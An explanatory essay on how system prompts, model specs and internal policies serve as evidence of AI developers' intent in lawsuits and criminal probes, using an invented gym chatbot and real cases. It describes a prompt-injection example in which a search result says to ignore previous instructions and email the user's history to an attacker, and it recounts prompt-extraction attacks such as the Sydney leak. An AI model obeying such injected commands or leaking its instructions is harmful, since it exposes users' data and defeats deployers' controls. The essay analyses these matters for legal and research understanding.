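# System prompts as evidence of what AI developers intended

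## What system prompts, personas and guardrails are

A system prompt is text that a company places ahead of a user's messages to direct how a chatbot answers. Users normally don't see it. It may give the chatbot a name and a manner, list subjects to avoid, describe the tools the chatbot can use or fix the length of its replies. Companies write these instructions in ordinary language, so anyone who gets hold of a system prompt can read it. After a chatbot causes harm, investigators, journalists and lawyers therefore look for its system prompt, hoping to learn what the company wanted.

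Chatbots run on large language models, programs that take in text and continue it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The numbers that determine which continuation the model favours are its weights. A company sets them by training the model on a very large body of text, and can adjust them later by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's behaviour without any text in the prompt. The company that trains the model is its developer, and the company that builds it into a product is the deployer. OpenAI is both in the case of ChatGPT. (Confusingly, OpenAI's own documents use "developer" for the outside customers who build on its models. Those customers are deployers in the sense used here.)

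### One message, from keyboard to reply

Take an invented case. A chain of gyms offers its members a chatbot, which it has built on another company's model. The gym's system prompt reads:

> You are Coach Rex, a blunt trainer. Never let members make excuses. Do not suggest seeing a doctor unless they ask. Discuss only training and diet.

One evening a member types that she has eaten nothing since yesterday, feels dizzy and wonders whether to skip her session. The chatbot replies that she should come in anyway, so she does and faints on a treadmill.

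The first two sentences of the prompt are a persona instruction, which gives the model a character and a manner. The other two are guardrails, a term for any rule, training or filter a company uses to try to stop a model from producing certain outputs. The line about doctors is a guardrail even though it works against the member and people tend to associate the term with safety.

The gym's software sends her words to the model as part of a list of messages, each labeled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published statement of how its models should behave, sets out five labels: "system" for messages that OpenAI adds, "developer" for the deployer's, "user" for the member's, "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies, and "tool" for results from programs such as a web search. In everyday use, "system prompt" covers both system and developer messages. OpenAI also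 states that it may insert system messages to steer the model, and that its customers, such as the gym, may not know these exist.

The transcript on the member's phone is also not a reliable record of what the model received. The product may have added facts it stored about her from earlier chats. In very long ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI shortens the history to fit the model's context window, and the user may not know which parts remain.

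The whole pile of instructions, with its order of priority, is the instruction stack. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, use the name "prompt stack" and point out that a reply can reflect instructions from several parties who cannot fully see one another's. OpenAI's version has six levels, from the top down:

- **Root:** rules in the Model Spec that no message can override. Most are prohibitions, for example on helping to cause catastrophic or direct physical harm.
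- **System:** rules that OpenAI sets in the spec or in system messages, and can vary by product or by the user's age.
- **Developer:** the deployer's instructions. The Coach Rex prompt sits here.
- **User:** what the member asks for.
- **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can displace. If a user wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the default against swearing lapses.
- **No authority:** the model's own earlier replies, tool results and quoted text. Commands that turn up there carry no force unless a higher instruction lends them some.

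A model that follows this scheme drops an instruction if it conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level one, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it looks like a mistake. OpenAI rewrote much of the spec in October 2026, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

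Under these rules, the gym's line about doctors takes priority over the member's preferences, but not over any root or system rule that covers her situation. The model has to work out from her one-sentence message whether such a rule applies to a dizzy person asking about a workout.

### Why system instructions usually outrank the user

Language models learn through training to rank some labels above others. A model processes all the messages, including their labels, as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in its basic mechanics gives one label priority over another. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on labelled conversations like those described above. To teach priority, a developer can include many cases in which the messages conflict and reward replies that follow the higher-ranking message.

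Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce an example from Wallace and colleagues (2024) in which a system message gives a chatbot access to a web browser. The user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night. One search result contains the score, and another contains a command to ignore all previous instructions and email the user's conversation history to an attacker. The model should report the score and ignore the command, because text from a tool has the lowest priority.

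Developers have commercial as well as security reasons for the ranking. A gym would be unlikely to pay for a Coach Rex persona that members could easily change. But the trained preference is only a strong tendency. The model sometimes fails to follow the system prompt, and sometimes text from a user or a web page leads it to do something else. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens and with what kinds of wording.

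### Where else a company can steer

Coach Rex's bluntness could come from training rather than the prompt. The developer, or a deployer with access to fine-tuning, could train the model on thousands of gruff replies and get much the same character with an empty prompt. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI withholds this text from users and deployers, though it sometimes shows them a summary, so an investigator who wanted the full text would have to get it from OpenAI.

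Many products also run filters, separate programs that check the member's message before it reaches the model and the draft reply before it reaches the member. A filter can block a message or replace it with stock text, such as a helpline number. A filter that catches talk of suicide might well let through a question about a skipped meal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, users' custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement among the parts of a product outside the model that also affect what users experience.

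All of these are forms of steering, the deliberate shaping of outputs by prompt, training, filter or choice of sources. The practical differences for someone reconstructing events afterwards are roughly as follows.

| Point of steering | Who sets it | Time to change it | Who can read it | Record it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's system message | Developer | Minutes | Developer's staff, and the public if the company publishes it | Edit history |
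| Deployer's system prompt | Deployer | Minutes | Deployer's staff, and users if it leaks | Edit history, logs of what the software sent to the model |
| Weights | Developer, sometimes the deployer through fine-tuning | Days to months | Nobody, in the sense in which one reads a sentence | Training data, grading instructions, saved model versions |
| Filters | Either company | Minutes for a threshold or word list, longer for a retrained filter | Staff | Settings, logs of blocked messages |
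| Tools and sources | Mostly the deployer | Minutes to days | Staff, and users where the reply cites its sources | Configuration files, saved search results |

System prompts can change within days, which matters a great deal when they are used as evidence. Neumann and colleagues, whose study contains the basketball example, also trace a week of changes to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 9 July 2025 xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a line permitting nearly the same thing. On 15 July it removed a passage about dry humour and vulgarity, and added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Someone reading the prompt on 11 July would presumably have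 found neither version of the politically incorrect line. Outsiders can reconstruct the sequence because xAI keeps these prompts in a public repository that dates every edit.

Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and many instruct their models to refuse requests to reveal them. Providers have some legitimate reasons for this, since a published prompt may give away proprietary work or help people get around the guardrails.

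### Prompt, spec and policy

Companies write other documents about how their models should behave, and these are easy to confuse with one another. They differ mainly in who reads them.

The model reads the system prompt at run time, while it is producing replies. Much of a typical prompt is practical detail that has nothing to do with intended behaviour. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, gives the list of available tools as an example.

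A model spec is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. Its readers are usually people, and the model may have no access to it during a conversation. OpenAI describes its own spec as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the behaviour the company wants but leaves out much of how the company produces it. A developer can still use a spec in training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the equivalent document for its model, Claude, as a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour, but acknowledges that outputs may not always match it.

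A spec is also partly a forecast, because OpenAI usually aims to write it up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour. OpenAI says models fall short of the spec because training may lag behind the latest edit, may teach something nobody intended, and cannot cover every situation that users come up with. The spec also changes, though more slowly than a prompt. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August 2026, and OpenAI updated the spec again on 29 October. So a spec is good evidence of what a company publicly said it wanted at a given date, but much weaker evidence of what a given model would do. Chan adds that a company is unlikely to publish its objectionable aims, such as making a model secretly loyal to a person or group.

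Internal content policies are instructions to staff and contractors. Graders use them to decide which sample replies to accept, and reviewers use them to judge what the filters should catch. OpenAI acknowledges that its public spec does not capture every internal policy distinction. The model may never be given the text of such a policy, but the grades are used in training, so the policy can still shape the weights. These policies may well reveal more about intent than the other two kinds of document, because a grading manual has to settle borderline cases one by one and someone has to approve it. If the developer of the gym's model had told its graders to mark a reply down for breaking character, even when a user mentioned feeling ill, that instruction would be stronger evidence of the developer's intent than anything in the Coach Rex prompt.

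### From text to intent

Neumann and colleagues observe that any attempt to regulate AI through system prompts relies on the instructions revealing what the system is supposed to do, and on the system complying with constraints written into them. Someone trying to prove intent after a particular harm has to establish more, four premises in all, because the dispute is about a specific text, company and reply.

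1. **Authenticity:** the text is genuine and was in force when the harm occurred.
2. **Attribution:** the text counts as the company's.
3. **Bearing:** the text shows a purpose or a state of knowledge that bears on the harm.
4. **Influence:** the text influenced the output.

Each can fail in the gym case while the other three hold.

Suppose another member made the prompt public by coaxing the chatbot into reciting it, which is called prompt extraction. The model generates the recited prompt as it does any other text, so it can garble a line or make one up. Even if the wording is accurate, the gym may have added the sentence about doctors a week after the accident. Chan raises one technical remedy, hardware-signed attestation, in which the machine running the chatbot issues a cryptographic proof of the prompt it is using. Outsiders could then check that the live prompt matches the published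 one, though attestation might reduce performance. It would help with the treadmill case only if the gym was already using it on the evening of the accident.

A reader with an exact copy of the prompt can still be wrong about who wrote it. A single trainer who had the password may have added the line about doctors without asking anyone. Or the product may let members customise their coach, and the member herself may have written "never let me make excuses" in January. The model's developer wrote none of the prompt, though it did train the model to follow instructions like these.

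The gym may have added the doctor line because the chatbot kept sending people with sore calves to a doctor, without anyone at the company thinking about fasting. In that case the line, terrible as it reads next to an account of a woman fainting, shows a wish for less nagging and perhaps some carelessness. But if the edit history carried the comment "members cancel when Rex takes dizziness seriously", the company would have known about the danger. The law grades such states of mind, from wanting a result down to failing to notice a risk, but the prompt's wording is the same in both cases.

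To test whether the doctor line influenced the reply, an engineer could send the member's message a few hundred times with the line and a few hundred times without it. If the chatbot tells her to come in about equally often either way, the line probably did not produce the reply. The cause might instead be the sentence about excuses, the fine-tuning, or a system message the gym never saw. To be reliable, the test needs the same model version and hidden messages that were in use that night.

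The premises establish different things, so the text can still be useful evidence if one of them fails. If the doctor line had no influence on the reply, it did not cause the fall, but it may still show what the gym was willing to risk. If it influenced the reply but shows no guilty purpose or knowledge, the gym may have caused an injury that it never had in mind. A harmless-looking prompt is weak evidence of innocence, because training could have put the same character in the model's weights, where it can't be read as text.

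## What the law means by intent

In ordinary speech, a person intends a result if she wants it. American law uses the word more broadly for some purposes, and many legal claims don't depend on intent at all. A system prompt can therefore be central to one lawsuit and matter much less in another over the same injury.

### Four levels of fault

The standard definitions come from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, published it in 1962, and many states have borrowed from it. Florida and California, where most of the cases below arose, keep their own older wording, but lawyers there draw much the same distinctions.

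Under the Code, a person causes a harmful result, such as an injury, *purposely* if it is her "conscious object" to cause it, and *knowingly* if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. She acts *recklessly* if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and *negligently* if she should be aware of such a risk but isn't. Recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, which makes criminal negligence harder to prove than ordinary civil negligence.

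The level of fault can decide which crime someone has committed. Under the Code, causing a death purposely, knowingly or with extreme recklessness is murder. Causing it with ordinary recklessness is manslaughter, and causing it negligently is the lesser crime of negligent homicide.

The four versions of the line about doctors below show what each level would require of a chatbot's developer. They assume that the company that trained the model behind Coach Rex also runs the service.

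| Level | Version of the line | State of mind at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "If members say they are dizzy, keep them training until they faint. We need the clips." | Staff wanted members to faint |
| Knowledge | "If members say they are dizzy, tell them to train anyway. A few faint every week, but attendance is up." | Nobody wanted it, but staff were practically certain it would happen |
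| Recklessness | "Do not suggest a doctor, even to members who say they are dizzy. Our nurse thinks someone could get hurt, but warnings put people off." | Staff knew of a serious risk and went ahead |
| Negligence | "Do not suggest seeing a doctor unless they ask." | The risk occurred to nobody, though it should have |

The chatbot might well give the dizzy member the same bad advice under all four versions. The first three reveal the writer's state of mind mostly through the second sentence, which gives a reason, and a prompt can work without reasons. Companies do sometimes include explanations in their prompts, because a model may apply a rule more sensibly when the prompt explains it, but few would write down reasons like these. An investigator is much more likely to find the fourth version, which is compatible with every level of fault, since someone who wanted members to faint could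 also have written it.

The Code also attaches the mental state to a particular element of the crime. Whoever wrote the fourth version certainly had a purpose, which was to make the chatbot mention doctors less often. Intending to write that version is easily confused with intending the injury, but only the latter is purpose with respect to the injury.

### Intent in civil cases

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, defines intent more broadly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, a case-law summary that courts often follow, a person intends a consequence if she acts with the purpose of producing it or knows that it is substantially certain to result. The first two versions of the line would both qualify. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes an older edition, under which someone who acts with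 such knowledge "is treated by the law as if he had in fact desired" the result.

The current Restatement's commentary limits the "substantially certain" test to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of people in a localised area. Without that limit, almost every mass manufacturer would be committing intentional torts. A large carmaker can be nearly sure that somebody will die in one of its cars this year, and a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users can be nearly sure that it will contribute to somebody's injury. ChatGPT's users are not a small, localised class, though the members of one gym might be, so a company's statistics about harm among ChatGPT's users are better evidence of recklessness or negligence than of intent.

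### Helping someone else commit a crime

Chatbot developers rarely commit the central act in a crime. More often a user does, and the question is whether the company helped. Aiding and abetting generally requires purpose. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that the helper must take some deliberate step to further the crime and must want it to succeed. Knowing about the crime and doing nothing is usually not enough. The Supreme Court similarly required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorist use of social media.

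A Just Security guide contrasts two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ads site, edited prostitution ads to remove explicit language and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more on some of the charges. (The main statute there was not an aiding-and-abetting law, but it required a similar specific intent.) FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. The guide highlights how detailed the help was, whether it was useful mainly to criminals, and how far the company had built its business around them.

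Those factors apply fairly directly to system prompts. A prompt that tells the model to be helpful and not to lecture is like FedEx's shipping service, even if some users are planning crimes. A prompt that lists code words for illegal goods, or tells the model how to help users reword requests that a filter would block, looks much more like the work of Backpage's editors. (Prompt wording has already figured in one criminal conviction, of the makers of the Chinese companion app Alien Chat.) Most prompts are of the first kind, so a prompt alone will rarely prove aiding and abetting.

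### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida is testing how far these rules reach. On 21 April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*, 2026). Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the shooting, had asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

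Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier says that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors need a human or corporate defendant with a guilty state of mind. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), cites the state's law on principals, under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it.

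In *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (2026), Ramsden and Loring, of the law firm Jones Walker, write that a prosecution could succeed if the developer meant the AI to help with crimes, realised that criminals would probably use it, or knowingly disregarded obvious dangers in its design. This seems too generous to the prosecution if the theory is aiding and abetting. Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires a conscious intent that the crime be done, so knowing that some users will misuse the product would not be enough, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting.

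Prosecutors could instead argue that the company itself caused the deaths through its own recklessness. Florida's manslaughter statute covers "culpable negligence", which despite its name is close to recklessness. But the precedents Just Security collected suggest that this is also difficult. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, on the theory that executives had known of the defect and had put cost first. The jury acquitted. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver and found no basis for charging the company. In California, however, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after two large dogs she kept in an apartment building killed a neighbour. She had received many warnings, and there had been about thirty incidents in which the dogs were out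 of control or threatening. The case against Knoller was strong because the warnings were about those two dogs. OpenAI's staff would presumably have to have been warned about something similarly specific, such as a known tendency of ChatGPT to keep helping users who show signs of planning an attack.

The subpoena covers all of OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users' threats to harm others or themselves and on cooperation with the police, from March 2024 to April 2026, with the date of every change. It also covers organisation charts for three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting. It doesn't list system prompts, but the policies are probably more useful because they may record what staff knew about threats. The charts would help match policies to the people in charge, though whose knowledge counts as the company's is a separate problem. Ramsden and Loring think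 the attorney general is looking for a pattern like the one in a New Mexico case, where a jury found Meta liable on evidence that it had known of specific harms to children, received repeated warnings and carried on. However, that was a civil case, which has a lower standard of proof than a criminal one.

The investigation has since grown to include the murders of two University of South Florida students, after officials learned that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. It was still open in September 2026. Uthmeier said at a press conference that his office was examining how involved executives had been, and asked "What intentionality was there?" He also called for a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, the law would cover firms with "practical control"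 over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. The legislature is unlikely to take it up before its next regular session in March 2027. The proposal may mean that Uthmeier doubts that existing law is adequate. By early December 2026 there had been no reports of charges against OpenAI.

### Defamation

Defamation law uses two levels of fault, depending on whether the plaintiff is a public figure. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Recklessness here requires the publisher to have had serious doubts about the statement's truth. Despite its name, actual malice has nothing to do with spite. A private person generally needs to prove only negligence.

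*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how hard both are to apply to a chatbot. In 2023 the editor of a website about guns asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several independent reasons. A reasonable reader in the editor's position would not have taken the reply as fact, because ChatGPT came with warnings about errors and the editor had checked the claim and found it false. The judge treated Walters as a public figure and found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had known of the statement, let alone doubted it. Knowing that ChatGPT sometimes makes things up did not amount to knowing that this reply was false. Walters also lost on negligence, because he had no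 evidence that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable company would. Nor had he suffered any damages that the law would compensate.

A system prompt could have changed the actual malice analysis only if it had been about Walters, or at least the kind of statement at issue. An instruction to accuse a named politician of crimes whether or not they happened would come close to proving actual malice by itself, but an instruction to sound confident would at most support a claim of carelessness.

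### Punitive damages in California

Punitive damages are extra money that a jury awards to punish a defendant. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, plaintiffs can get them in tort cases if they prove malice, oppression or fraud. Malice covers conduct intended to injure the plaintiff, and also "despicable" conduct carried on with a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, so it has a different meaning here than in defamation. Oppression is despicable conduct that subjects someone to cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of their rights. Fraud includes deliberately concealing an important fact to cause harm. In practice, the minimum is something like an aggravated form of recklessness. Plaintiffs must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which California juries are told means showing that the claim is highly probable. Most other civil claims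 need only be more likely true than not.

The Pinto cases show how much the choice of claim matters. The Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide, but a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy badly burned in another Pinto fire. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million, and in 1981 an appeals court upheld the reduced amount, reasoning that conscious disregard of safety counted as malice. California did not yet require clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who are suing over their son's suicide, are seeking punitive damages, so what OpenAI's staff knew could affect how much they are awarded, even if they can win compensation without proving that knowledge.

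### Claims that mostly do not need intent

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the product causes, regardless of what anyone at the company knew or intended. The main obstacle for plaintiffs has been showing that a chatbot is a product, because these rules developed around physical goods.

The best-known ruling on this point is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.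 Conway did dismiss the claims for intentional infliction of emotional distress, a tort that does require intent or recklessness. Futurism attributes that dismissal to the difficulty of proving such distress when the person who suffered it has died, so it was not a finding about the company's state of mind.

*Garcia* is a limited precedent because the judge had to assume at that stage of the case that the plaintiff's factual claims were true, and another trial court is free to disagree. The parties later settled, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the product question as still open. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, says early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. Two senators proposed settling the question by statute. Their bill, the AI LEAD Act, would class AI systems as products, according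 to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), an announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

In a product case, a system prompt is evidence of how the company designed the product. The line about doctors would matter because of what it made Coach Rex do, and the plaintiff would try to show that a safer line was available. Conway's distinction could be hard to apply here, because a persona instruction is part of the app's design but also determines what a fictional character says. A defendant might argue that the resulting words are expression, and *Garcia* ended without fully resolving that question.

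Negligence claims don't require anyone at the company to have noticed the danger either. Knowledge still matters, because a company has to guard only against harms it could reasonably foresee. OpenAI relies on this limit in a separate federal suit over the Florida State shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If an internal memo had predicted such an attack, it would badly damage that defence, even though negligence is not a claim about intent.

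Many consumer-protection laws require only that a company's statements were likely to mislead a reasonable customer. Florida's civil suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026 and separate from the criminal investigation, includes claims with different intent requirements. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation among the suit's claims. Of these, only fraud clearly requires a guilty mind, because the speaker must know that the statement is false or not care whether it is true. Florida is also seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation of its consumer-protection act. The act reserves these penalties for "willful" violations, but it uses a negligence standard, defining "willful" to include cases in which the company should have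 known that its conduct was deceptive.

### The case for dropping intent

Ayres and Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue that courts should largely give up looking for intent in cases about AI. They reason that AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do, so if liability depends on the intention behind a harmful act, a company could escape liability by handing the work to a program. They think people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

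When an intention is missing or unknowable, courts can already ascribe one to someone regardless of what she was thinking, or measure her behaviour against an outside standard such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would use both approaches. The law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law now requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design and run the program would have to show reasonable care. For defamation, they would have to choose training data carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and keep the system up to date.

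They also answer the free speech objection. Courts require proof of a guilty mind in speech cases because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may censor themselves. A program, they argue, has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. This is right about the program but less convincing about the company, because a developer facing a negligence suit over every false sentence about a public figure might train its chatbot to refuse all questions about public figures. Users would then lose the accurate answers along with the false ones.

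The proposal is also hard to apply in large areas of law, most clearly to criminal guilt. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the Supreme Court held that a judge may not instruct jurors that the law presumes people to intend the ordinary consequences of their acts, because the prosecution has to prove intent. So the kind of presumption that Ayres and Balkin propose for programs could not be used to convict a developer of a crime that requires intent. The proposal is also hard to apply to the size of an award, which can depend on the defendant's state of mind. California's rule on punitive damages depends on conscious disregard, and Ayres and Balkin note that federal copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful.

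People write most system prompts, and people have intentions. Ayres and Balkin accept this for users. In their view, someone who designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, has acted with actual malice. The same reasoning should apply to a company employee who puts such a request in a system prompt. Their argument works best for harmful replies that nobody at the company asked for, which are probably the great majority. For these, reasonable care is a sensible test for compensation, and the victim doesn't have to prove what anyone was thinking.

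### Circumstantial evidence and wilful blindness

When intent does matter, plaintiffs and prosecutors almost never have a confession, so they rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a jury can infer another fact. American courts don't treat it as inferior to direct evidence, and people have gone to prison on circumstantial evidence alone. A genuine system prompt is direct evidence of what the company told the model to do, but it is usually circumstantial evidence of why, and its value depends on the surrounding facts. The line about doctors would look much worse if it had appeared the day after a complaint about fainting, or if an engineer had tested it, seen dangerous replies and released it anyway.

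Companies can also try not to know things, but the law treats deliberate ignorance, or "wilful blindness", as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The defendant in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying, and the lawyer found none.

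For a chatbot, the equivalent might be an executive who suspects that a persona is encouraging self-harm and cancels the planned tests so that no report will exist. Merely failing to run tests would not meet the second condition, though it could well be negligent or reckless. A developer that avoids reading its customers' prompts to protect their privacy would not meet it either, unless privacy were only a pretext. Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but not for the purpose that aiding and abetting requires.

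### How much a text proves

Statisticians have a measure for the strength of evidence, the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of finding the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless for deciding between the two. To update a belief, multiply the odds before seeing the evidence by the ratio:

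odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator is trying to establish whether someone at Coach Rex's developer knew that dizzy members were at risk. Before seeing the prompt, the investigator puts the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The prompt contains the line "Do not suggest a doctor, even to members who say they are dizzy." The investigator estimates that 30% of companies that knew of the danger would have such a line, compared with 3% of companies that didn't. The line is therefore 10 times as likely if the company knew, so the odds become 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%.

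Out of 1,000 such companies, 200 know of the danger, and 60 of those have the line. The other 800 don't know, and 24 of them have it. An investigator who finds the line is therefore looking at one of 84 companies, 60 of which know of the danger.

The numbers are invented, and courts are wary of this kind of arithmetic. In *People v. Collins* (1968), California's Supreme Court overturned a robbery conviction because the prosecutor had multiplied probabilities that had no basis in evidence. But even rough numbers help show which features of a text matter as evidence. Here the mention of dizziness matters, because someone unaware of the danger would have little reason to think of it. For the original line, "Do not suggest seeing a doctor unless they ask", the figures might be 10% and 8%. The ratio is then 1.25, and the probability rises only from 20% to 24%. If the investigator finds no line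 about dizziness, the figures are 70% and 97%, and the probability falls to about 15%, which helps the company a little.

A probability of 71% would be enough for an ordinary civil claim. It would probably not be enough for punitive damages in California, which require clear and convincing evidence. That standard has no official figure, but commentators often suggest around 75%. Proof beyond reasonable doubt requires far more. The investigator could add other evidence by multiplying the odds by a further likelihood ratio for each piece, provided that the pieces are independent of each other both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Two leaks of the same prompt are not independent in this way, so the second would add little.

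All this assumes that the line is really in the prompt. Suppose the investigator has only a leaked copy, which a user extracted from the chatbot, and there is a 5% chance that the chatbot would have produced the dizziness line whatever the real prompt contained. The ratio then drops from 10 to about 4.3, and the probability that the company knew falls from 71% to 52%. The drop is this large because, if the company knew nothing, a dizziness line in the leaked copy is more likely to be invented than genuine.

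## Is the text genuine, complete and in force?

The 5% chance of an invented line in that example was illustrative. The real chance depends on how the prompt was obtained. Users can extract it from the chatbot, the company can publish it or expose it by accident, or a court or regulator can make the company hand it over.

| Route | What the investigator gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction by users | The model's own rendering of its instructions | The model may paraphrase, leave things out or invent them |
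| Accidental exposure | Usually the exact stored text | It may be a draft, or only one part of the prompt |
| Voluntary publication | The text the company chose to release, often with a date | The live prompt may differ |
| Compelled production | Stored text, edit history, staff comments | Slow, usually confidential, and limited to what the company kept |

Accidental exposure tends to happen when a company ships a prompt inside software that customers install, as with some coding assistants. Anyone who unpacks the software can read the stored text word for word, but not anything the company's servers add later.

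### The Sydney leak

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to recite a list of instructions that preceded his messages, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The list gave the chatbot the codename Sydney and told it not to disclose the name. Willison (2023), a software developer and blogger, quoted another line, which told Sydney to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

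At first, outsiders could not tell whether the list was real. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* raised the possibility that the model had made it up or that it was out of date. Liu acknowledged that the date in the text looked odd, but said the chatbot kept reciting similar text. On 9 February another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by a different method, which Ars Technica took as confirmation that it was not a hallucination. This was good evidence but not conclusive, because Bing Chat could search the web and Liu's version was already online. (Five days later the chatbot found von Hagen's own tweet about the leak when he asked what it thought of him.)

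On 14 February, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to The Verge that the list was genuine. She also called it "part of an evolving list of controls", so her confirmation did not establish when any particular line was added or how long it would stay.

### How accurate extracted prompts are

For *Just Ask* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues had an AI coding agent question 41 commercial models in January 2026 until each described its instructions. In these tests and some others, they scored the agent's copy for similarity to the real prompt wherever they knew it. Software converts each text into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Texts with the same meaning score close to 1.

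| Model or product | How the researchers knew the real prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A component of Claude Code | Unpacked from the installed software | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI had published it | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI | Open-source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI | Open-source code | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | The researchers wrote it | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | The researchers wrote it | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The researchers wrote it | 0.70 |
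| Claude Opus 4.5 | The researchers wrote it | 0.60 |

Telling a model to keep its prompt secret made little difference. The average for the last four rows fell only from 0.72 to 0.68.

These scores measure similarity across the whole text, but a lawyer usually cares about one line. If a copy turned "Do not suggest seeing a doctor unless they ask" into "Suggest seeing a doctor if they ask", the score would probably barely change, even though the copy would have lost the sentence that counts against the gym. The Coach Rex calculation also requires the probability that a particular line is invented, which a similarity score does not measure.

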